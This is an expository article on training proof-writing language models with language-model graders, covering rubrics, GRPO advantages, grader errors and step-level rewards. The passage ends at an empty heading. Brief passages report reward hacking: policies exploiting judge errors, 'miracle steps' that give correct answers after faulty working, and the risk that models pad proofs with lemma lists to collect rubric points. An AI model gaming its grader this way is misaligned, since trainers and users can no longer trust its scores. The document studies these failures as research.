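# Language-model graders as training rewards for written mathematical proofs

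## Why proofs need a different reward from answers

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement through steps that each follow from what came before. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and since 2025 several research groups have trained models to write them better. They mainly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, some procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A short program can compute the reward when the solution to a problem is a number, but a proof has to be read to be scored. These projects usually use another language model, called a proof grader, to read each proof and return a score.

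### Rewarding the final answer

The older method rewards a model for reaching the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large training run that used this method to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, putting the final answer of each attempt in a fixed place, such as a box. A rule-based program compared that answer with the known one, and a second rule checked the layout. The learning algorithm then made the better-scoring attempts at each question more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

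DeepSeek placed no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer. It also chose not to use a neural network as the judge for reasoning tasks, because it had seen such judges lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors. That choice was easy for problems with known answers, but anyone who wants to train on written proofs at scale has to reconsider it.

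Answer matching can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form from the key, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method "simple but brittle" for this reason, and developers often add symbolic simplification to catch such cases. These faults can be fixed, but the two limits that matter for proofs are more fundamental.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

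Suppose a problem asks for the largest value of xy, where x and y are non-negative numbers that add up to 2. One attempt reads, "Swapping x and y doesn't change xy, so its largest value must occur where x and y are equal. Hence x = y = 1, and the answer is 1."

The answer is right, but the argument is invalid because symmetry alone does not force a maximum to occur at equal values. The expression x² + y² is also symmetric, yet under the same condition, x + y = 2, it equals 2 at x = y = 1 and 4 at x = 2, y = 0. A proof needs a step such as xy = x(2 − x) = 1 − (x − 1)², which can never exceed 1. A program that checks only the final number gives both solutions full marks, and the update then makes the appeal to symmetry more likely in future attempts. Training will discourage the shortcut on problems where it produces a wrong number, but if most of the training problems happen to have symmetric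 optima, training will still reinforce it on average.

How often a right answer rests on a faulty argument depends heavily on the problems and the model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with final-answer rewards. The models gave the right answer to 80.1% of the problems and sound reasoning for 39.7%, so about half of the right answers rested on a faulty argument. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, they gave 13 right answers but no sound solutions. One error type was "solution by guess", where a model finds a pattern in a few cases and never proves that it continues.

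Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that models with similar answer scores differed widely in how often their proofs were also correct. When human judges required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, accuracy fell by about 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for OpenAI's o3.

However, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems, because it is hard to reach a correct answer through invalid steps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and the figure would also be low if it had missed errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and found a false step in 24 of 154 physics solutions with correct answers. Their count includes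 any false claim in the working, even if the answer did not depend on it. Correct answers with flawed reasoning seem especially common on olympiad problems, perhaps because the answers are often small integers or tidy formulas that a model can guess from small cases.

### Problems with nothing to compare

The second limit is that a problem beginning "Prove that there are infinitely many..." already states its conclusion, so every attempt, good or bad, ends with the same sentence. Of the 204 competition problems that Guo and colleagues collected, 58 were of this kind.

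*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained on answers still frequently wrote invalid proofs, and often declared a proof valid despite obvious flaws.

### Ways of scoring a proof

Mathematical olympiads already have a scale for grading proofs. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each contestant receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each problem. The contestant's team leaders and the host organisation's coordinators read the paper independently, following a marking scheme approved by the Jury of team leaders, and then meet to settle the score.

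The steps on this scale are uneven, so a score of 3 does not mean three-sevenths of a proof. In *Contest Rules FAQs*, an unofficial guide, former IMO coordinator Chen explains that 7 means a solved problem, 6 a tiny slip and 5 a small gap outside the central idea. A 2 or a 1 means real progress without a solution, and special cases or pages of busy work get 0. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare and mostly occur on problems with two parts. Points for the parts also don't simply add up, since a scheme may give 2 points for either half of a problem and 7 for both.

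Researchers measure every other grader against human experts, but human experts are slow. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs of an experimental OpenAI model in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. The same article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on grading olympiad proofs for training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." For the Open Proof Corpus, thirteen judges took four weeks to grade just over 5,000 proofs, enough for about ten of the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's run.

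A language model can read the proof instead. It may use a marking scheme, a problem-specific list of what earns points, what earns none and what loses them. In step-level grading, it judges each step separately. This approach builds on work such as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which found that feedback on every step trained more reliable models than feedback on the result alone. A verifier, such as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, searches the proof for errors and scores it without using a reference solution (a known correct proof). Formal verification needs no reader, because a small program checks every inference, but someone must first write the proof in a formal language such as Lean.

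### From scores to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way to turn such scores into training. For each problem the current policy writes a group of attempts, and the grader scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

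A positive advantage makes the text of an attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. In the basic version, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces a sloppy line in a good proof and discourages a good line in a bad one. To prevent abrupt changes to the policy, training limits how much a single update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability, and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

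Four proofs of the same theorem that score 7, 3, 0 and 0 have a mean score of 2.5 and a population standard deviation of 2.87. If a complete proof instead scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Proof | Score out of 7 | Advantage | All-or-nothing score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.57 | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | 3 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.58 |
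| D | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.58 |

These figures use the group size as the divisor, as does the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Using one less than the group size, the other common convention, would make them all slightly smaller in magnitude without changing any signs.

Partial credit moves the policy slightly towards proof B. All-or-nothing scoring moves it away from B, exactly as hard as from the two attempts that achieved nothing. Partial credit does not guarantee a push in the right direction, though, because a proof's advantage also depends on the other proofs' scores. If the other three had all scored 7, B's 3 points would have earned an advantage of −1.73, and the policy would have moved away from it.

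Partial credit matters most on hard problems. If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. *RePO* (2025) links this weakness to tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. (With equal rewards, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the version in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator.) Suppose four attempts score 3, 1, 0 and 0 on the seven-point scale. An all-or-nothing grader would fail all four, but with partial credit the best attempt gets an advantage of 1.63. However, partial credit also requires the grader to make finer distinctions, which it can get wrong as well.

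### When the grader is wrong

A false acceptance is a flawed proof that the grader passes as correct, and a false rejection is a correct proof that it marks as flawed. Because GRPO compares attempts with one another, a single grading mistake changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose the grader wrongly gives proof C 7 points. The advantages become 0.93, −0.42, 0.93 and −1.44. Training now reinforces the flawed proof as strongly as the correct one, and the partial solution B has a negative advantage. If the grader instead gives proof A a 0, B becomes the only attempt with a positive advantage, and the policy moves away from the one complete proof it found.

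Over a long training run, accepting a flawed proof is probably more dangerous than wasting a good one by rejecting it, because acceptance rewards the policy for a particular kind of flaw, which it can then produce more often.

Training on a grader's scores therefore helps only if the grader can see errors that the writer makes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity. Let J(f) be the average quality of what a model f writes. Now give more weight to the outputs that a grader g scores highly, for example by keeping only those above some threshold. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement:

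gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g) − J(f)

For example, suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 30 are correct. One grader accepts 24 of the correct proofs and 14 of the 70 flawed ones. Of the 38 proofs it accepts, 63% are correct, compared with 30% before grading, so the gap is 33 percentage points. Another grader accepts the same 24 correct proofs and 56 flawed ones. Of the 80 proofs it accepts, 30% are correct, so the gap is zero. Both graders wrongly reject the same share of correct proofs, but only the first gives the policy anything to learn from.

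Song and colleagues measured the gap on school-level word problems and competition mathematics, using answer keys to measure true quality. The gap was larger when the grader was stronger and smaller when the writer was stronger. The smallest models had almost no positive gap when they graded themselves, even though they could solve some of the problems. When a model trained repeatedly on its own verdicts, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and the problems had answers, so the numbers may not apply to proofs. More recent results on self-training are similar, with exceptions. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), small models often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones while revising them, though the paper also cites other experiments in which models of similar size improved.

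Shao and colleagues wrote that, for written proofs, the lack of a gap between a model's ability to verify proofs and its ability to write them hinders further improvement. Dekoninck and colleagues found one likely cause when they asked four models to judge proofs. Three of the models were less accurate on their own proofs than on those of other models. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and did better on those of every other model. A model that writes a flawed argument because it believes the argument is valid is likely to accept it when grading.

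A separate and stronger grader avoids some of this, at least for a while, but the policy's remaining errors become harder to spot as it improves. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers warned that an old reward model might no longer suffice for the current policy, and they tried retraining it on the policy's latest attempts.

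## Marking schemes written for each problem

Grading is easier when the grader is given a list of what a good solution contains. A strong model can write this list once for each problem, and a cheaper model can then apply it to every attempt during training.

### Turning a list of criteria into a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested marking schemes as training rewards on questions in medicine and science. It didn't train on proofs, but it compared two basic ways of turning a list of criteria into a single score.

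For each question, one language model read a reference answer and wrote at least seven criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall, the last meaning a common mistake to avoid. In the first method, a second model, the judge, checked every criterion separately, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the response had earned:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

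Here c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short lists of criteria. Answer matching is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer agrees with the key.

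If a list has one criterion of each kind, the total weight is 2.9. A response that misses only the optional criterion earns 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, while one that misses only the essential criterion earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. That may be fair for medical advice, where a response can be useful in several separate ways. But in a proof, the essential criterion may be the step that everything else depends on. An argument that misses it would then prove nothing but still earn 0.66, equivalent to more than 4 points out of 7.

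In the second method, the judge saw the whole list with its labels and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. This method worked better overall. It beat a judge with no list by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, although they are easier to inspect.

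In a separate experiment on HealthBench, models trained with lists based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for lists written without them. Lists written by humans gave 34.8%, so machine-written lists based on reference answers were about as useful. A fixed list of general criteria for all questions did worse than lists written for each question. Removing the pitfalls from the lists did not change the score, perhaps because it is hard for a model to guess which mistakes another model will make.

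### How a model writes a marking scheme

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, developed a way of writing such lists for proofs, which later projects have adopted. They collected 145 problems from six competitions and called the set ProofBench. For each problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the statement and the reference solutions and wrote a marking scheme out of 7. The prompt followed advice from Evan Chen, the former IMO coordinator mentioned earlier, and asked for three lists:

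- Checkpoints earn points for progress. At least 4 of the 7 points must go to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work.
- Zero-credit items earn nothing. Typical examples are restating the problem or making a conjecture without proof.
- Deductions take off 1 or 2 points for a typical mistake, or cap the score at a certain value. The grader applies only the largest deduction.

The caps compensate for the weakness of the weighted sum by limiting the score of a proof with a serious flaw. For example, in the scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof with a flawed central lemma cannot score more than 5, however many other checkpoints it reaches. If the official solution allows several approaches, the prompt requires a separate chain of checkpoints for each. The grader scores only the best chain, so a proof cannot earn full marks by combining two half-finished approaches.

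Two experts compared the resulting schemes side by side and rated each from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (as good as an expert human grader would write). In the first round, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote schemes for 18 problems, and the experts preferred Gemini's overall.

In the second round, adding an example to the prompt, taken from schemes that Chen had written for another competition, did not help. On 36 problems, one expert preferred the scheme written without an example 13 times and the scheme written with one 10 times. The other expert's count was 17 to 8, and the remaining pairs were ties. Both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes from this round a 2 or a 3. In the final dataset, the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

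The experts complained mainly that many schemes gave points for just stating a lemma, definition or formula. A human contestant gains little from this, but a model that makes thousands of attempts could learn to open every proof with a list of relevant lemmas. The experts also noticed that the schemes usually tied partial credit to the official solution. For one problem, the competition's own scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the student had proved. The generated schemes instead divided the points among the steps of the official proof, so a student who proved a weaker bound by other means might get nothing.

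### Two proofs under one scheme

Suppose the problem is to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n. The reference solution factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6.

A scheme based on this solution might give 2 points for the factorisation, 2 for proving divisibility by 2, 2 for proving divisibility by 3, and 1 for combining the two because 2 and 3 have no common factor. Checking particular values of n earns nothing. If either divisibility proof is missing or wrong, the grader caps the score at 4.

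The first attempt reads, "We have n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). One of any two neighbouring integers is even, so the product is even. For n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 the values are 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 3, so n³ − n is always a multiple of 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides n³ − n."

The second attempt uses induction: "For n = 1 the expression is 0, which 6 divides. Going from n to n + 1 increases the expression by 3n(n + 1). Since n(n + 1) is even, the increase is a multiple of 6. So if 6 divides the expression for n, it also divides it for n + 1."

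The first attempt does not prove divisibility by 3. The second is complete, but it never factors n³ − n or treats its divisibility by 2 and by 3 as separate goals.

| Item in the scheme | Points | First attempt | Second attempt, literal reading | Second attempt, flexible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Divisible by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Divisible by 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
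| Combination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap at 4 | | −1 | | |
| Score | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Under a flexible reading, the grader looks for steps that serve the same purpose as the checkpoints. Writing the increase as 3n(n + 1) replaces the factorisation, and the factor 3 and the even number n(n + 1) show divisibility by 3 and by 2. The grader must understand the second proof well enough to see that it is complete. A literal reading requires much less understanding but gives this correct proof no points.

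The difference matters a lot in training. Suppose two other attempts at the problem only check small cases and score 0. Under the literal reading, the four scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the flawed proof an advantage of 1.73 and the correct one −0.58, the same as the two small-case attempts. Under the flexible reading, the correct proof gets 1.44 and the flawed one 0.42. A second chain of checkpoints for induction would have the same effect as the flexible reading, but only if the model that wrote the scheme had identified induction as a possible approach.

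### Training a small proof writer

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used schemes of this kind to train a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. They also released their data and code, so their training method is unusually easy to follow.

They began with two public collections, one from the Art of Problem Solving forums and the other from official competition solutions. They removed problems with images, easy problems and purely computational ones. A small model, GPT-5-Nano, flagged doubtful statements, disputed solutions and proofs with large gaps, and they removed those too. To keep test problems out of the training data, they excluded all problems from 2025 competitions and any that closely resembled one in their two proof benchmarks. About 5,000 problems remained, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each in the format of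 Ma and colleagues.

One of these problems concerns a sequence that starts at 1. Each later term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number c, and the task is to prove that the sequence eventually becomes periodic. The scheme gives 1 point for a suitable bound on the number of divisors, 4 for proving that the sequence is bounded, and 2 for explaining why a bounded sequence of this kind must repeat. A proof that assumes the sequence is bounded earns no points for concluding that it is periodic.

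Each training batch contained 64 problems with 16 attempts each, so the grader had to read 1,024 proofs per batch, and speed mattered. To choose a grader, the researchers subtracted the average score for each problem before measuring each candidate's error. GRPO makes the same subtraction, so a grader that gives every attempt one point too many doesn't affect training.

Qu and colleagues first tested five prompts on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did best with a strict prompt adapted from Ma and colleagues. Its average error was 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the flexible version. The second test used 60 problems from the training set, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had an average error of 1.16, barely better than the smaller model's 1.19, so they chose the smaller and faster one. Models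 from Alibaba's Qwen3 family could not reliably work through every item in a scheme. Showing GPT-OSS-20B the reference solution as well as the scheme raised its error slightly, to 1.26, and the final grader did not see the reference solution.

An average error of 1.2 points is about a sixth of the scale. A grader with errors this large can probably tell a good proof from a bad one in most cases, but its ranking of two partial proofs is much less reliable.

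Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the base model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They collected about 7,500 proofs, but a smaller set of 4,300, with one correct proof per problem, gave a better starting point. But imitation also taught the model to write too much, often hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its attempt was failing. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of attempts ran over the length limit.

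To filter the problems by difficulty, the researchers had the original base model attempt each one 128 times and used GPT-OSS-20B to grade the attempts. They removed problems the model solved at least 70% of the time and those it never solved. Most of the remaining problems were hard for the model but solvable, which makes the attempts in a group more likely to receive different scores. Besides groups of 16 attempts, the researchers tried groups of 4 and 8. With 16, only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt in the group. They then ran GRPO on the scheme-based scores, without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

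Hard proofs can need more reasoning than a training run can handle in one turn, which was limited here to 50,000 tokens. With a reasoning cache, the model works on the problem for a while, briefly summarizes its progress, and then continues from the problem and the summary alone. Training used three such turns, and a separate frozen model wrote the summaries to save time. Models trained with and without the cache did about equally well in a single turn, but the one trained with it improved more when given several turns.

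The scores below are percentages. On the two proof benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs, and each score is the average of three runs. IMO-AnswerBench consists of olympiad-level problems with final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
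| With extra computation per problem | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

On IMO-ProofBench, almost all of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added half a point, less than the variation between runs. On ProofBench, imitation added 13.8 points and reinforcement learning another 11.6. In the last row, the model writes several proofs, combines them over a number of rounds and picks a winner, without further training. This uses about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt, and brings the model close to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 58.7 and 66.7 on the two proof benchmarks.

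Reinforcement learning helped on one proof benchmark but not on the other. The training schemes copied the format of ProofBench, so the model may have learned what schemes of that type reward. It may also have learned to finish its proofs within the limit. But neither explanation seems sufficient, and at least some of what the model learned from the schemes was better mathematics. Reinforcement learning also added 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which requires only a correct final answer and uses no marking scheme, while imitation had added less than 2.

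Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training schemes and also graded the proofs in the evaluation. If it tends to overlook certain gaps in proofs, its schemes may not deduct marks for them, and the evaluation would then miss the gaps that training had allowed. Using a different model as the training grader reduces this risk but does not remove it. A team member graded a sample by hand and mostly agreed with Gemini, which sometimes gave slightly higher marks.

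The training grader, GPT-OSS-20B, was also weak at writing proofs, scoring 38.4 on ProofBench, lower than the model it had helped to train. According to the argument about the generation–verification gap, a policy that overtakes its grader should soon stop getting useful feedback. A marking scheme may delay this, because it gives the grader a stronger model's knowledge of what the proof needs.

### Schemes for problems with answers

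Rubrics can also replace answer matching on problems that do have answers. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one type, called a miracle step, the correct expression appears with no derivation after wrong or incoherent working. In one case, the model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

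The researchers suspected that the model was recalling answers from its earlier training data. To test this, they had it give answers without any working and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other faulty solutions. This is consistent with recall but doesn't prove it, because some of these answers may be easier to guess.

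Mang and colleagues' remedy had three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The researchers told it not to use vague words such as "rigor" and to list actions that a grader could observe, such as stating the theorem that links a calculation to the conclusion. They discarded problems that Gemini had answered wrongly. Gemini then scored a varied set of solutions against the rubrics. Finally, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which they call the rubric reward model, to predict Gemini's scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded close predictions.

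They then trained two copies of another 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems. One received the usual final-answer reward, while the other received the rubric score. On the 2024 AIME, they gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The model trained on answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained on rubric scores solved 62.6%. Because one success in 1,024 attempts was enough, these figures measure what a model can occasionally do, and its typical attempt may be much worse.

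Across the paper's tests, the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Cases in which the model ignored a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, fell from 232 to 113. Unproved assumptions that happened to be right, like the symmetry argument in the earlier example about xy, fell only from 213 to 167. Errors that had no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118. The paper attributes this increase to longer working, which leaves more room for small slips.

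Of the solutions that the reward model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged whether the final solutions were sound. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human annotators, found close agreement, and saw no sign that it favoured the model trained on rubrics. However, they did not train a model on scores that Gemini gave without rubrics, so they could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of learning from a strong teacher.

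### When a proof takes another route

The main objection to marking schemes is that they favour the reference solution. The induction proof above is one example, and a scheme from the QED-Nano project is another. The task is to count pairs of lattice paths that do not meet. The usual solution subtracts the intersecting pairs, which it counts using the reflection principle, swapping the ends of two paths where they first cross. The scheme gives 5 of its 7 points for steps in that method and the other 2 for the total number of pairs and the final answer, 1,750. A solver who correctly counted the pairs in a different way could get at most 2 points from a grader that applied the scheme literally.

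Ma and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for parallel chains of checkpoints in their prompt, and some of the schemes for QED-Nano contain them. One geometry scheme has a main chain and a second for solutions that work directly with angles. But the experts who rated the schemes pointed out that a model cannot foresee every approach. So Ma and colleagues also told their graders to treat the scheme as guidance and give equivalent credit for valid alternatives, as they had told the human experts to do.

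That second instruction helps only some graders. o3's scores differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average with the flexible instructions and by 1.10 with strict ones. (ProofGrader, the best grader in the paper, combines several flexible runs of o3.) Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the strict instructions, which cut its error from 1.34 to 1.23. GPT-OSS-20B also did better with a strict prompt. That prompt still included an instruction to give credit for valid alternatives, but it added one to penalise any missing step of the scheme automatically. The two contradict each other for a proof like the one by induction.

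A grader that follows the marking scheme strictly can be more accurate on average and still misjudge the proofs that matter most for training. Many attempts that depart from the scheme are presumably wrong, and a weaker grader will accept fewer of them if it doesn't try to be flexible. But it will also mark down the occasional valid proof that takes an unexpected route. Such proofs are too rare to affect average accuracy much, yet on a hard problem one may be the only correct attempt in its group. Qu and colleagues did not report how often their grader marked down proofs of this kind.

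Tests against human experts may also understate the problem, because the experts and the model used the same schemes. Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme for each problem, written by the same model and from the same prompt as the original, and o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. Part of the original agreement therefore came from sharing a scheme, even though the experts were free to depart from it.

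Mang and colleagues instead tried to keep the reference solution's approach out of the rubric altogether. Their prompt prohibits criteria for particular methods and divides the points among the general parts of a solution, such as choosing a strategy, verifying the required properties and drawing the conclusion. For the induction proof, such a rubric could give points for checking the first case and proving the step to the next. It would be less useful to a grader that cannot identify the hard steps, because it no longer marks the central difficulty. They also warn that their reward model stays fixed while the policy improves, so it may undervalue valid reasoning of a kind absent from its training data.

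## Grading and rewarding individual steps

Marking schemes divide a proof's points among its parts, but in QED-Nano the policy still received a single number for the whole text. Many graders described as "step-level" also return one score after inspecting every step. A different approach gives each step its own reward, which applies only to the tokens in that step. The two approaches train the policy differently even when the grader finds the same errors.

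### An error at step 3

Suppose the task is to prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3. One attempt reads:

1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are both even.
3. The number p − 1 is a multiple of 4.
4. Since p + 1 is even, (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8.
5. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and p is not, so (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 3.
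6. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, 24 divides p² − 1.

Step 3 is false for p = 7. Step 4 relies on it, step 5 does not, and step 6 combines steps 4 and 5.

Suppose the grader scores whole proofs as pass or fail, and one of three other attempts passes. Every step of this attempt, including both the correct factorisation and the false claim, then has an advantage of −0.58. Giving correct steps a reward of +1 and incorrect steps −1 can avoid this, but it requires a rule for the steps that come after an error.

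| Step | One score for the whole proof | All steps after an error are wrong | Only steps that rely on the error are wrong | Earlier steps assumed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.58 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.58 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | −0.58 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | −0.58 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Researchers have used all three rules to label steps. For *LeanPRM*, a dataset for training verifiers, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) marked every step after the first error as wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, a test for graders, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or derived from one. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated solutions with a judge that assumed the earlier steps were correct.

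All three have drawbacks as rewards. Marking everything after the error as wrong punishes step 5, which is sound. Assuming that earlier steps are correct lets a policy assert the hard part of a problem without proof and earn credit for whatever follows from it. Tracing which steps rely on the error avoids both problems, but it still pushes the policy away from step 6, which is how a correct proof would end. Giving steps 4 and 6 zero reward would probably be better, because their reasoning is sound but they establish nothing.

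How a grader treats the steps after an error matters much less when it returns a single verdict, because one fatal error is enough to fail the proof. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested several grading prompts with different rules. Under one prompt, the grader stops at the first error. Under another, it skips everything that relies on a critical error but still checks independent parts, such as another case. If it finds a gap in the justification instead, it assumes that the conclusion holds and continues.

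### From process supervision to Hard2Verify

Training with feedback on each step is called process supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.) used about 800,000 human step labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. To avoid the cost of human labels, later projects had a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer.

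Proofs have no final answer to count in this way. Pandit and colleagues also point out that the method measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. They note that rewarding policies with such models had brought only limited improvement over rewarding the outcome.

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, became a standard test of whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution. Most of its problems have short answers, and Pandit and colleagues count only about 10% as open-ended. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result at the time, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

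Hard2Verify uses solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. The researchers kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling every step and could consult the official solutions. A step passed only if it was correct and properly justified, and 58% of steps passed. Errors usually appeared a few steps into a solution.

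Each score below is a balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on flawed ones. In the last two columns, a grader gets a flawed solution right only if it names the step where the first error occurs. A grader that never reports an error scores 50 in every column.

| Grader | Each step | Whole solution | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
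|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 | 66.1 |
| o3 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 60.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.2 | 83.9 | 46.1 | 66.4 |

All five models were better at telling whether a solution contained an error than at locating it. GPT-OSS-20B, the training grader in QED-Nano, judged whole solutions as well as the larger GPT-OSS model but was much worse at locating the first error when asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error in about 52% of the flawed solutions and recognized only about 52% of the correct ones as correct. Both models did much better when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first step marked wrong as the location of the error. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model check each one more closely. However, it made some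 weaker models worse on a stricter measure.

Weak graders marked almost every step as correct. For example, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that Gemini had proved for only one value.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the fraction of steps each model wrote correctly with the fraction of its own steps that it labelled correctly. The second was consistently higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a model that labels all its own steps "correct" gets the same figure for both.

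Newer results cover only the grading of whole solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four 2026 models with a grading prompt of their own and measured balanced accuracies from 81.0 for Claude Opus 5 to 86.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. Because GPT-5 was tested with a different prompt, these figures don't show whether the newer models are better or worse than it.

### Labels for training a verifier

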